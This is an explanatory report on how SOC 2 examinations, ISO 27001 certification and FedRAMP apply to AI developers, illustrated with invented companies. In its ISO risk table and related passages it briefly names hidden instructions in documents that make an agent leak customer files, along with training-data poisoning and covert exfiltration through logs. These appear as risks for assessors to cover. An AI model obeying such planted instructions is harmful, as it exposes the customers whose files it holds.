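The significance of the exception depends on its cause. If a technical fault let one request through, the damage is probably small. If any engineer could take access and ask for approval later, the control hardly existed, and it was partly luck that 24 tickets were approved on time. The accountant may test more grants, and will consider whether another control made up for the failure. For example, a quarterly review might have confirmed that the engineer needed the access.

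The accountant then chooses one of four opinions:

| Opinion | When the accountant gives it | What it could take at Brindle |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The description is accurate and the controls met the criteria in all material respects | The late approval was isolated, and a later review confirmed the engineer's need for access |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it is confined to part of the examination | Nobody reviewed the use of the emergency account, so Brindle did not meet CC6.2, but it met the other criteria |
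| Adverse | The problems are material and pervasive | For most of the period, managers ignored access requests and engineers released untested code |
| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence, and what is missing could be pervasive | Brindle lost its access and change records for half the period |

A SOC 2 report can therefore contain both an unqualified opinion and a list of exceptions. In that case, the accountant judged the exceptions too minor, separately and together, to stop the company from meeting the criteria. A bank that uses Brindle's API to handle medical claims may judge differently, so it needs to read the tests and their results as well as the opinion.

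### What an accountant can conclude about the model

In SOC 2 work, accountants largely approach AI by examining the machines, people and procedures around a model. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) points out that AI systems share features such as authentication, access controls and infrastructure with ordinary systems. The firm would therefore apply the same principles to AI systems, once it thoroughly understands the application's design, data handling and configuration.

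An accountant can establish in this way that only authorised engineers could replace the model files, or that Brindle ran its usual tests before each release. These findings do not show that the model's answers are true or that it refuses dangerous requests. If Brindle ran poor tests before every release for a year, the control would still have operated as described.

Processing integrity, the SOC 2 category most closely related to a model's answers, concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Baker Tilly, writing about SOC 2 for AI, reads this broadly as calling for models that "consistently deliver reliable outputs". The firm suggests controls for using only approved training data, testing for accuracy and bias before release, recording every version, and monitoring for errors and declining performance after release. But it notes that the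 accountant considers these controls in relation to the company's stated objectives.

That qualification severely limits the category. A payroll service's specification determines the right answer, so the accountant can recalculate an employee's wages and compare the results. How much an accountant could check at Brindle depends on what the company has promised.

Suppose Brindle promises to pass each prompt in full to the model version the customer selected, return the whole answer and bill for it correctly. These are ordinary processing integrity commitments. If the API switched customers to a smaller, cheaper model at busy times without telling them, the accountant could find the switch in the records and report an exception.

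Brindle might also promise that answers will fit a format the customer sets, such as the fields of an invoice form. Software can check every answer against the format, and the accountant can repeat the check. An answer that passes can still contain the wrong amount.

A more ambitious promise would be that every new model reads the totals correctly from at least 98% of the invoices in a published test set. The accountant could confirm that Brindle tested the right version and held back any model that fell short, and could even rerun the test. This would provide evidence about the model's outputs, but only on the test set. A customer whose invoices are handwritten or in another language might get much worse results.

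If Brindle promises only "helpful and accurate answers", the accountant has no agreed way to tell a pass from a failure. Re-performance is of little help because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The category therefore tests a developer only against its own specifications, and a developer that specifies little can fail in few ways. A developer that omits the category, as OpenAI's latest report does, is not tested on it.

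Companies have met a similar problem in financial reporting. FEI (2026), an association of finance executives, published a framework that recommends checking an AI system's results instead of trying to audit its inner workings. Its methods include comparing the system's outputs with known correct answers or with the outputs of an independent "challenger" model. Brindle could adopt either method as a control, and an accountant could test it under processing integrity. Both methods are easier to apply to tasks with a correct answer, such as bookkeeping, than to most of what people ask a chatbot.

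The AICPA is developing a separate certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that it covers the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

### The revision of the criteria

Accounts from 2026 seem to disagree about whether SOC 2 now covers AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* describes "forthcoming changes" to the Trust Services Criteria that will deal with emerging technologies such as AI. Tevora writes that companies have no replacement criteria to implement, and Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* finds that the 2026 attestation proposals do not change the criteria.

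AICPA's documents show that these accounts are compatible. Its website still lists the 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus, and Colby (2023) confirms in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the 2022 update did not change the criteria. The criteria list no risks specific to models. An accountant can still ask about poisoned training data or manipulative prompts under the general criteria on risk assessment and system operations, but has to think of these risks independently.

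On October 28, 2026, AICPA asked for comments on a proposed update to the SOC 2 criteria, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some and add others. The draft also contains new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Comments close on January 15, 2027. If AICPA approves the update, it will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt it earlier.

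Two other sets of rules are being revised at the same time, which probably explains some of the confusion. In February and March 2026, the Auditing Standards Board, an AICPA body, proposed changes to the attestation standards, which cover how accountants carry out examinations of every kind. The changes would apply from June 15, 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that AICPA also proposed an update in November to the criteria for management's description of the system.

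The new AI topics would have a limited effect because they are points of focus, which are not binding. A developer without a specific control against prompt manipulation could still receive an unqualified opinion if its other controls met the criteria. But the points would make prompt manipulation harder to overlook, and many developers will add controls against it if companies respond as EY expected in 2022.

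The change will also be slow to reach customers, because a developer that waits for the deadline and then chooses a twelve-month period would not have a report under the new criteria until about the start of 2029. Brindle can already write a control against data poisoning and have the accountant test it under the existing criteria. For now, a customer who wants to know whether an accountant considered such attacks has to search the report's list of tested controls.

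## ISO 27001: how a certification body audits an AI developer's security management

An ISO 27001 auditor checks some of the same controls that an accountant tests for a SOC 2 report on a single service, but mainly examines how the company decides which controls it needs and whether it keeps them working. The certificate covers this management system. At Brindle, the invented developer, the system would include a written policy on model weights, the person responsible for it and the meeting where executives review it.

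Brindle had planned to certify only its API. Suppose it now adds its training cluster to the scope, although clause 4.3 does not require this.

### What clauses 4 to 10 require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO 27001. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and a company claiming conformity may not exclude any of them (IEC, 2022).

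| Clause | What the company must do | Example from Brindle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determine which issues and outside parties matter to its security, and set the scope | Brindle lists its customers, regulators and two hosting companies |
| 5 Leadership | Have top management set a policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources | The chief executive approves the policy and a budget for security staff |
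| 6 Planning | Assess risks, decide how to treat them and set objectives | Brindle scores the theft of an unreleased model |
| 7 Support | Ensure that staff are competent and aware of the policy, and keep documents in order | Researchers learn why they may not copy weights to a laptop |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans, and reassess risks at intervals and when something significant changes | Brindle repeats its assessment before it rents a third cluster |
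| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and have top management review the system | An engineer from another team audits the access reviews |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | After a late access review, Brindle finds out why nobody noticed |

The clauses form a cycle in which the company plans, acts, checks and corrects. Most would read the same in a standard on quality or the environment, because ISO uses a common structure for its management standards. Most of what is specific to information security is in Clause 6.

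### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists 93 reference controls. *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, an online outline of the companion guidance, sorts them into 37 organisational, eight people, 14 physical and 34 technological controls. The 2013 edition had 114 controls, but the 2022 revision merged similar ones and added 11 new ones. Two of the new controls listed by Security Magazine, data leakage prevention and monitoring activities, are useful against the theft of model weights, although none of the 93 deals specifically with AI models. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* gives October 31, 2025 as the deadline for moving to the 2022 edition, so any certificate still valid at the end of 2026 should refer to that edition.

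The controls are short and general. For example, Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* gives the full text of the control on segregation of duties: "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." Brindle has to work out which duties conflict in a research team.

Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the final draft of the current edition, a company first determines which controls it needs to address its risks. It may design these controls itself or take them from any source. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control.

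The Statement of Applicability records the result. It must give the reasons for including or excluding controls and indicate whether each necessary control is implemented. A control can therefore be listed as necessary but not yet implemented, and a customer who obtains the document should check for this.

### One risk: an insider copies a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that training software saves at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. At Brindle, 80 researchers can read the checkpoints of the next model. One of these researchers might leave for a competitor and take the latest checkpoint.

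Clause 6.1.2 requires Brindle to set its criteria, including the level of risk it will accept, and to name an owner for each risk. Brindle must then assess the potential consequences and the "realistic likelihood", and compare the result with its criteria. ISO does not supply a scale. Like many companies, Brindle scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

- Likelihood is 1 for a chance below 1% a year, 2 for 1–5%, 3 for 5–20%, 4 for 20–50% and 5 for anything higher.
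- Impact runs from 1, a nuisance, to 5, a threat to the company's survival.
- Brindle accepts a risk that scores 8 or less and treats anything above that.

Brindle knows of no past theft of a checkpoint, so it has to estimate the likelihood. Its security team assumes that one researcher in 500 would steal a checkpoint in any given year. With 80 researchers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.998⁸⁰, or about 15%, which scores 3 for likelihood. A competitor with the checkpoint could save a year of research, so Brindle scores the impact as 5. The two scores multiplied together give a risk score of 15.

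In its rules for certification bodies, ISO (2024) lists several ways to treat a risk. Brindle could avoid this one by not saving checkpoints, but then a crash might cost it the whole training run. Insurance would share the financial loss without getting the model back. Brindle could also retain the risk "by informed choice", which its own limit of 8 rules out. It decides to make theft less likely, with five controls:

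| Control | Source | What Brindle does |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Annex A, 5.15 | Cuts the number of people who can read checkpoints from 80 to 12; the others run experiments through a tool that never shows them the files |
| Segregation of duties | Annex A, 5.3 | Requires a second person to approve any copy that leaves the cluster |
| Data leakage prevention | Annex A, 8.12 | Blocks large uploads to unknown destinations |
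| Monitoring activities | Annex A, 8.16 | Alerts the security team when someone reads an unusual number of files |
| Daily cap on outgoing data | Brindle's own design | Makes it slow to move a complete checkpoint over the network |

With 12 readers instead of 80, the chance of a theft falls to about 2.4%. That chance scores 2, which gives a risk of 10, still too high. Brindle estimates that the other four controls would stop at least two attempts in three, which brings the chance down to 0.8% and the risk to 5. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment. The risk owner, Brindle's head of research infrastructure, must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk before the process is complete.

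The calculation is less exact than it looks. If one researcher in 100 would try, rather than one in 500, the same controls would leave a chance of almost 4% and a risk of 10, and Brindle would have to do more. An auditor can check the arithmetic and ask where the guess came from, but neither the auditor nor Brindle has the data to choose confidently between one in 500 and one in 100.

### The audit, from documents to certificate

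Before the audit, Brindle has to tell the certification body about any confidential records it will not show. TÜV NORD CERT's *Description of the Certification Procedure* (2022) explains that the body decides whether it can adequately audit the system without them. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client arranges access. An AI developer can usually withhold details of its training methods, because an auditor needs to see who can open a checkpoint but has little need to see its contents.

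Stage 1 deals mainly with documents. The auditors review the scope and the risk assessment method and results, and check whether Brindle has planned and carried out internal audits and a management review. They also judge whether Brindle is ready for stage 2. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Certification Regulation for Information Security MS* (2023) requires stage 2 to follow within six months, or Brindle must repeat stage 1.

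In stage 2 the auditors compare what people do with what the documents describe. They interview staff, read records and visit the relevant areas. For the checkpoint risk, they might ask the owner why a score of 5 is acceptable, compare the list of 12 readers with the cluster's actual permissions, and look for the second person's approval on recent copies. The rules for certification bodies include guidance on which Annex A controls to check by system testing or visual inspection, and what evidence to expect.

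A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement. *Major nonconformity*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Other nonconformities are minor, but several minor ones about the same issue can add up to a major one. If one of Brindle's teams reviews access a month late, the nonconformity is probably minor, but if every team does, it could be major because the review process isn't working.

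The grade given to a nonconformity is open to argument because the auditor has to judge its effect on the whole management system. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, published a complaint that failing a requirement of the standard no longer automatically counts as a major nonconformity, as it did under the 2011 rules for certifiers. Auditors may not, however, record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement".

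TÜV NORD CERT gives a client six weeks to report what it has corrected, or what it will correct and by when. TÜV AUSTRIA accepts a plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but requires the client to correct a major one, which the auditors confirm from documents or a second audit. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. Brindle could therefore receive the certificate while still carrying out a plan to fix its access reviews. A SOC 2 report would list the late reviews as exceptions, but an ISO certificate normally does not mention nonconformities.

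The certificate lasts three years. Under TÜV AUSTRIA's timetable, a company certified on July 15, 2023 would have surveillance audits by July 15 in 2024 and 2025, and a recertification audit covering every requirement again by July 15, 2026. If the company misses a date, TÜV AUSTRIA suspends the certificate for six months and then withdraws it.

An AI developer can change a lot between yearly audits. TÜV AUSTRIA prints the valid Statement of Applicability on the certificate and issues a new certificate whenever that document changes. A company that adds Annex A controls generally needs a special audit. Releasing a new model or giving an agent wider permissions does not require a special audit if the list of controls stays the same, although the developer should still reassess its risks under clause 8.

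### Accreditation and audit time

Brindle pays the body that certifies it, so accreditation is meant to give customers a reason to trust that body. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which covers information security. *Annex II(F1)*, a checklist from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission, includes the requirement that the certifier be independent of whoever performs the client's internal audits.

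Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over managing this recognition from the IAF and ILAC on January 1, 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. UKAS, the British accreditation body, says that existing accreditations remain valid while a new mark replaces the old ones, so a buyer may currently see either. A certificate from an unaccredited body carries much less weight. TÜV NORD CERT, for instance, treats a company that holds one as a new client.

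The rules also set how long an audit should take, measured in days of work by one auditor and based mainly on the number of people in scope. IT Governance's *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs* reproduces the table from the 2015 edition, and a worked example in European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)* (2024) uses matching figures for 50 and 150 people.

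If 150 people work on Brindle's API, the initial audit takes 13 days. Adding the training cluster and its 150 staff raises the total to 300 people and the audit to 15 days. The certifier may count a group doing identical work as the square root of its size, so if 64 of the 300 answer routine customer questions, they count as 8. This reduces the total to 244 people and the audit to 14 days.

Brindle could not reduce the count of its research staff in the same way. European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, determination of initial number of persons* (2024) allows the square root only for simple, repetitive jobs with little effect on the management system, and the certifier has to justify each use. Brindle also has to count freelancers who work under its control, because the 2024 rules include people outside the organisation, according to usd AG's *New Requirements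 of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*. That could matter to developers that hire many contractors to rate their models' answers.

The certifier then adjusts the total for factors such as outsourcing and complexity, but normally cannot reduce it below 70% of the figure in the table. The surveillance audits that follow are smaller, according to Brand Compliance, a Dutch certification body.

Even the initial audit is short. Brand Compliance says about 30% of audit time goes on planning and writing the report. Of Brindle's 14 days, that leaves about ten for the audit, or one working week for two people. If they spent all of it on the 93 controls and none on the clauses, they would have about 50 minutes per control. Audit time also grows much more slowly than the company. The table in a British version of IT Governance's guide gives only 27 days for 6,801 people. Still, the difference between 13 and 15 days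 is too small to be a strong reason for leaving a training cluster out of scope. Preparing the cluster for the audit would cost Brindle far more than the two extra days.

### Risk criteria that the company sets itself

Tallow, another invented developer, also has 80 researchers who can read every checkpoint, and it uses the same five-point scales and the same limit of 8. But it measures impact by the revenue it would lose in the following year. An unreleased model earns nothing, so Tallow scores the impact of its theft as 2. With a likelihood of 3, the risk is 6, which is under the limit, so the risk's owner accepts it and all 80 researchers keep their access.

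Both companies can be certified. Clause 6.1.2 requires each to apply a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results", and Tallow does so if it scores all its risks by their effect on next year's revenue. A good auditor would probably object that the results are not valid, because losing a lead over competitors costs money later. But Tallow sets its own criteria, and the auditor has no outside figure for how much protection a checkpoint should have. According to ISO's introduction, the standard is used to assess a company's ability to meet its "own information security requirements". BSI's *Conformity assessment* similarly describes certification as assurance that a system is in line with the organisation's policy and the standard.

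Tallow's security policy must commit it to satisfying the requirements that apply to it, so a law or contract that called for strict protection of weights would limit its choices. Tallow must also document its reasoning, and a named person must accept the risk. If someone later steals a checkpoint, Tallow's records will show who decided that 80 people could read it.

The public's interest is harder to include. A note in ISO's definition of risk associates information security risk with threats that could "cause harm to an organization". If a thief used Tallow's model to attack hospitals, Tallow's risk calculation would include the hospitals' losses only if they led to lawsuits or lost customers, or if Tallow chose to count them. Clause 4.2 requires a company to determine which outside parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address. Tallow could name the public as one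 of these parties, but the clause doesn't require it to.

### Does the method oblige a developer to consider model-specific risks?

There are good reasons to let companies set their own criteria. The standard has to fit both a dentist's office and a cloud provider, and no single limit on acceptable risk would suit both. A fixed list of threats would also go out of date. Nine years passed between the last two editions, and in that time language models went from a research topic to a product. TrustedSec's *Why Risk Assessments Are Essential for Information Security Maturity* argues that a framework cannot account for every organisation's circumstances, and that requiring organisations to assess their own risks forces them to consider risks the framework does not address.

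Whether this holds for AI developers depends on the wording of clause 6.1.2, which requires the company to identify risks "associated with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability for information" within its scope. The clause defines these risks by their effect on information and does not list possible causes. It gives mixed results when applied to models. The readings below are interpretations and assume that the developer has put the relevant system in scope.

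| Event | What the clause demands of the developer |
|---|---|
| An insider or hacker copies the weights | It must consider this, because the weights are information and lose their confidentiality |
| Someone plants harmful examples in the training data | It must consider a loss of integrity, but could overlook this way of causing one |
| A document contains hidden instructions that make an agent reveal a customer's files | It must consider disclosure of the files, but could list only stolen passwords and careless staff as causes |
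| A competitor trains an imitation on the answers the API gives | Arguable: the competitor obtains some of what the model can do, but no confidential file leaves the company |
| A model gives a user dangerous advice | Nothing: all the information may remain confidential, intact and available |

So TrustedSec's argument is right about the general kinds of loss but too optimistic about specific attacks. The method requires Brindle to ask how its customers' files could leak, but Brindle has to identify hidden instructions in a document as a possible cause on its own. A team that has never heard of such attacks will produce a risk register that looks complete but omits them. The fifth event is outside the scope of information security, so a developer that wants to manage it systematically needs something else, such as ISO 42001.

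The method also depends on the company's motives. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* reports that Jatin Sehgal, who leads EY's certification business, criticised companies that seek ISO certification only to meet compliance demands. Such a developer has little reason to look for risks that would require it to add controls.

The auditor is therefore the main safeguard against a gap in the register. One item on the Hong Kong checklist is whether the certification body knows the technological developments relevant to each client, which for Brindle should include attacks on models and agents. An auditor would probably need that knowledge to ask where Brindle considered hidden instructions. If Brindle has agents in scope and never considered such instructions, the auditor has grounds for a nonconformity under clause 6.1.2, though Brindle could reply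 that its entry on leaked files already covers the risk.

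## FedRAMP: how an AI service is certified for US government use

An ISO 27001 auditor starts from the risks the company has identified, whereas FedRAMP gives every provider a list of controls or outcomes to address. FedRAMP also requires providers to keep supplying evidence after certification. Each federal agency, not FedRAMP, decides whether to use a certified service for its own systems.

Suppose Brindle, the invented developer, is ready to apply for certification of its government environment. It can choose between two paths, but the older one will soon stop accepting new applicants.

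### Rev5 and 20x

The older path, Rev5, takes its name from the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a code, such as AC-02 for account management or AC-17 for remote access. FedRAMP sets a minimum list of these controls, and the provider records how it implements each one. On the traditional Rev5 route, a federal agency must also sponsor the service, complete its own approval and send FedRAMP a signed letter.

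The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. A provider on this path applies directly to FedRAMP, without a sponsor, and demonstrates a set of outcomes called Key Security Indicators. According to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, 20x replaces document-heavy reviews with evidence of outcomes and automated checks.

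Rev5 and 20x treat network security differently. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) relates one indicator, on restricting network traffic, to 13 entries in NIST's catalogue. On Rev5, Brindle would describe how it meets each of those entries that its class requires. On 20x, it would have to show that its machines limit traffic, but with more freedom in how to do so.

The Consolidated Rules of June 24, 2026 govern both paths. FedRAMP announced the opening dates for 20x when it launched the rules, and its *What's Changing in 2026* gives the end dates for Rev5.

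| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | The rules bind new applicants on 20x |
| August 2026 | FedRAMP opens 20x to Class A applications on August 3 and to Classes B and C on August 31 |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules bind existing certifications and new Rev5 applicants, with grace periods that vary by topic |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications |
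| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date, unless FedRAMP receives other instructions |

In October, FedRAMP (2026) was still publishing proposals for a 20x pilot for Class D, the rough successor to High. If the regular path to Class D is not open by June 2027, a developer without that certification will have to join the pilot or sell through a cloud host that already has it.

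### What a class tells an agency

| Class | Where FedRAMP presumes it adequate | Automated checks per indicator on 20x | History of results on 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with very little risk | Optional | Optional |
| B | Most low-impact agency systems | At least one, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | At least two | At least 6 months |
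| D | Most systems at any impact level | At least four | At least 18 months |

An agency can also use a Class B or C service in some higher-impact systems if it adds safeguards of its own.

A FedRAMP class shows how much assurance the provider supplies. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the rules describes the classes as grades of security, but FedRAMP rejects that reading. Some services with excellent security choose Class A or B to keep their prices down. Brindle could protect its model servers equally well in Class B or Class C, but in Class C it would have to give agencies more evidence of that protection.

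### Certification and the agency's own decision

Before an agency uses a cloud service, one of its officials has to accept the risk of running it in a particular system. This approval is called an Authorization to Operate. The agency first rates its own system as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause. It then reads the provider's package and decides whether the service is suitable and what it must configure itself. An agency could correctly accept Brindle's service for drafting press releases and refuse it for summarising disability claims.

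When the certification was called "FedRAMP authorization", many people inside and outside government mistook it for a blanket acceptance of risk on behalf of every agency.

Agencies also use or avoid services for reasons unrelated to security. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September. A month later, GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with Anthropic. FedRAMP status could not have settled the dispute because it was about what the military may do with Claude.

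### A Class C application on 20x

Brindle starts by getting listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace and working out which of its systems fall within the Minimum Assessment Scope. It then addresses more than 40 Key Security Indicators, covering subjects such as staff training, logging, backups and suppliers. Some are more about people than machines, such as the one on whether executives support the company's security goals.

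Class C requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator and a record of the results over at least six months. Brindle's government environment is new and has no such record, but Brindle can still apply if it has the checks in place and agrees to build up the record.

FedRAMP also limits how old the evidence can be. A FedRAMP-recognised assessor must have completed an independent assessment within the three months before the application. If the assessment is three to nine months old, the assessor can review what has changed instead of starting again. Brindle must itself have checked the whole package within the seven days before applying. It must also apply in its own name, because FedRAMP found that applications from assessors left it unclear who was responsible for the contents.

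The assessor verifies that the provider implemented what it documented and validates that the implementation produces the intended result. To do both, the assessor has to examine the running service, including the underlying code where appropriate; FedRAMP does not accept a review of documents and screenshots instead. The assessor may test samples, but FedRAMP expects a well-automated service to check most of its security measures in full, which would avoid much of the sampling problem in a SOC 2 examination.

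Brindle puts the assessor's findings into its package, including any failures and disagreements. The assessor then confirms that Brindle has not changed their meaning.

After certification, Brindle must supply an Ongoing Certification Report every quarter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, each report must list the vulnerabilities the provider has accepted, its incidents, its major changes and the agencies that use the service directly. The yearly independent assessment must cover every indicator.

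The first report of a security incident is due within 15 minutes for the more serious incidents in Class D, and within one business day for the mildest in Classes A and B. This rule covers only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, federal customer data. If a thief copied Brindle's model but clearly never reached any agency's data, Brindle would not have to report the theft under this rule.

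### One indicator on a cluster of model servers

The indicator on restricting network traffic requires a provider to keep reviewing whether its machines are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". It does not specify which connections are appropriate, so Brindle has to decide.

Brindle's government environment has 200 model servers, which need few connections. Prompts arrive from a gateway, finished models arrive from an internal download service, and logs go out to a monitoring system. Brindle blocks everything else in both directions and sets up two automated checks:

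- Every 15 minutes, a program compares the firewall rules on each server with the approved version.
- Every hour, a program on each server tries to reach an internet address that Brindle controls. Another program tries to reach each server from outside. All of these attempts should fail.

The firewall comparison is verification and the connection test is validation. FedRAMP gives a similar example, in which the provider confirms that the firewall rules are in place and then tests whether they block traffic. The rule on automated methods does not require one method of each kind, but two versions of the same check would miss the same faults.

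For instance, an engineer might open a route to a single download site to repair a driver and forget to close it. The firewall comparison detects this within 15 minutes, but the connection test keeps passing because it uses a different address.

Now suppose technicians add a second network card to 40 of the servers so that models load faster, and the firewall rules apply only to the first card. The comparison passes on all 200 servers because every rule matches the approved version. The connection test makes an outside connection through the second card and raises an alarm.

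If Brindle takes three days to respond to the alarm, the test records 2,880 failures (40 servers × 24 hours × 3 days). Over six months, the outgoing test runs about 873,600 times, so Brindle can report a success rate of 99.7% even though a fifth of the cluster had an open route to the internet for three days. An agency that reads these metrics should look for the longest failure and the number of machines it affected, as well as the average.

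An assessor can start by comparing the code that sets the firewall rules with the rules on the live servers. The assessor can also ask Brindle to open a forbidden route on a spare server to see whether the alarm goes off. The assessor should also compare the list of servers in the test with the full inventory, because a test that skips the 40 altered servers will show no failures.

Neither check examines what passes through the permitted connections. An intruder could hide agency data in the log messages without changing either result. On October 13, 2026, FedRAMP linked the indicator to more controls in NIST's catalogue, two of which deal with preventing and detecting the covert removal of data. But it lists them as related controls, and a 20x provider does not have to document each one the way a Rev5 provider would.

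### Class A and the SOC 2 report

Class A lets a provider use an assessment it completed within the past 12 months. The assessment must be SOC 2 Type II, GovRAMP (a similar scheme for state and local government), or FedRAMP Rev5, including its discontinued "Ready" status. An ISO 27001 certificate does not qualify. One likely reason is that it contains no test results for an agency to read. A SOC 2 Type I report does not qualify either.

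FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* recommends that most companies new to the federal market start with Class A. It warns them against going straight to Class C or D unless an agency contract requires it.

The provider must submit the complete SOC 2 report, proof of the audit engagement and a schedule for the next report. If time has passed since the report's period ended, it also submits a letter covering the gap. It must also address seven of the Key Security Indicators, including the one on network traffic, and some FedRAMP rules, such as those on incidents and vulnerabilities. FedRAMP wants a proper summary for each requirement and tells providers that "see SOC 2 report" is not much help. Having a FedRAMP assessor review the package before submission is optional.

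In most Class A applications that rely on SOC 2, the accountant's report will therefore be the main independent evidence. An agency needs to check which system the report describes. Brindle's report covers the business API but not the government environment, so the API is the natural candidate for Class A. To use SOC 2 for the government environment, Brindle should first add it to the system description and wait for the next report.

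### How AI services have fared

Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that, in early November, seven services held Class A, about 26 held pilot certifications from before the Consolidated Rules, and only one held a full Class C. The status of the four AI companies in Will's report was as follows.

| Service | Class | Status on 20x |
|---|---|---|
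| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | C | Pilot certification |
| Google's Gemini for Government | B | Pilot certification |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | C | Full certification |
| Anthropic's 20x listing | Not stated | Initial implementation, not yet certified |

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI services, but only to conversational ones for routine use by federal workers, which gave chat services a head start. To qualify, a provider had to show demand from at least five large agencies or obtain a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. FedRAMP gave qualifying providers extra support and accepted their submissions outside the normal window. According to FedScoop, the priority also meant that OpenAI did not have to find a sponsoring agency.

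ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, joining on September 2, 2025, and OpenAI planned to reach 20x Low by early November. The government shut down for six weeks that autumn, and the FedRAMP Marketplace lists OpenAI's certification date as January 9, 2026. This was probably the Low certification, because FedRAMP granted the first Moderate certifications in the 20x pilot on March 6 (FedRAMP, 2026). OpenAI announced its Moderate status on April 27. The Marketplace shows one agency authorization, but this is a poor guide to how many agencies use ChatGPT because FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on reuse in July.

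The government edition has OpenAI's main GPT models but does not yet have the image, speech, transcription, realtime or life-science models that commercial customers get. The web version is limited to chat mode, while the desktop version includes Codex. Web search uses stored copies of pages instead of the live web, so its results can be out of date. An agency that moves from the commercial edition can transfer its conversations but not the files attached to them.

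The FedRAMP High status that Google claims, as listed in the table, applies to offerings other than Gemini for Government, so an agency needs the FedRAMP package for the specific offering it plans to use.

In May 2026, FedRAMP listed *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, from the AI search company Perplexity, as Class B, with a certification date of February 1. The service then held a pilot Class C certification, and in late October it became the first to meet all the final Class C rules. MeriTalk reports that these rules require more assurance than the pilot did. OpenAI and Perplexity are therefore both in Class C but have not met the same requirements. Buyers can see the difference because the Marketplace has marked pilot certifications since October 21.

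Perplexity's certified service searches the live web, which requires a connection outside its environment. OpenAI's service uses stored pages, so it does not need one for search, though OpenAI does not give this as its reason for using them. Class C evidently allows either design, so an agency concerned about its queries leaving the environment has to compare the two packages.

Anthropic has only begun the process. Its FedRAMP Marketplace listing shows an application on 20x, with no class and no agency authorizations. However, federal workers already use Claude through other companies' certified environments.

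### A developer's own certification or a certified host

MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports that Claude for Government, which Palantir hosts, became generally available on September 30. Amazon also offers Claude at FedRAMP High through its Bedrock service, but Anthropic tells customers that Claude Enterprise bought through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online software store, is not FedRAMP authorized.

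The two arrangements give an agency evidence about different companies. If Brindle certifies its own service, the assessor examines Brindle's engineers, release process and support staff wherever they could affect agency data. If a cloud host runs Brindle's model, the assessor examines the host. Brindle is then a supplier, and the certification is evidence about Brindle only so far as the host must manage supplier risks. That may be enough for an agency whose prompts never reach Brindle, but it is weak evidence that Brindle protects its own copies of the model or that nobody tampered with the model before delivery.

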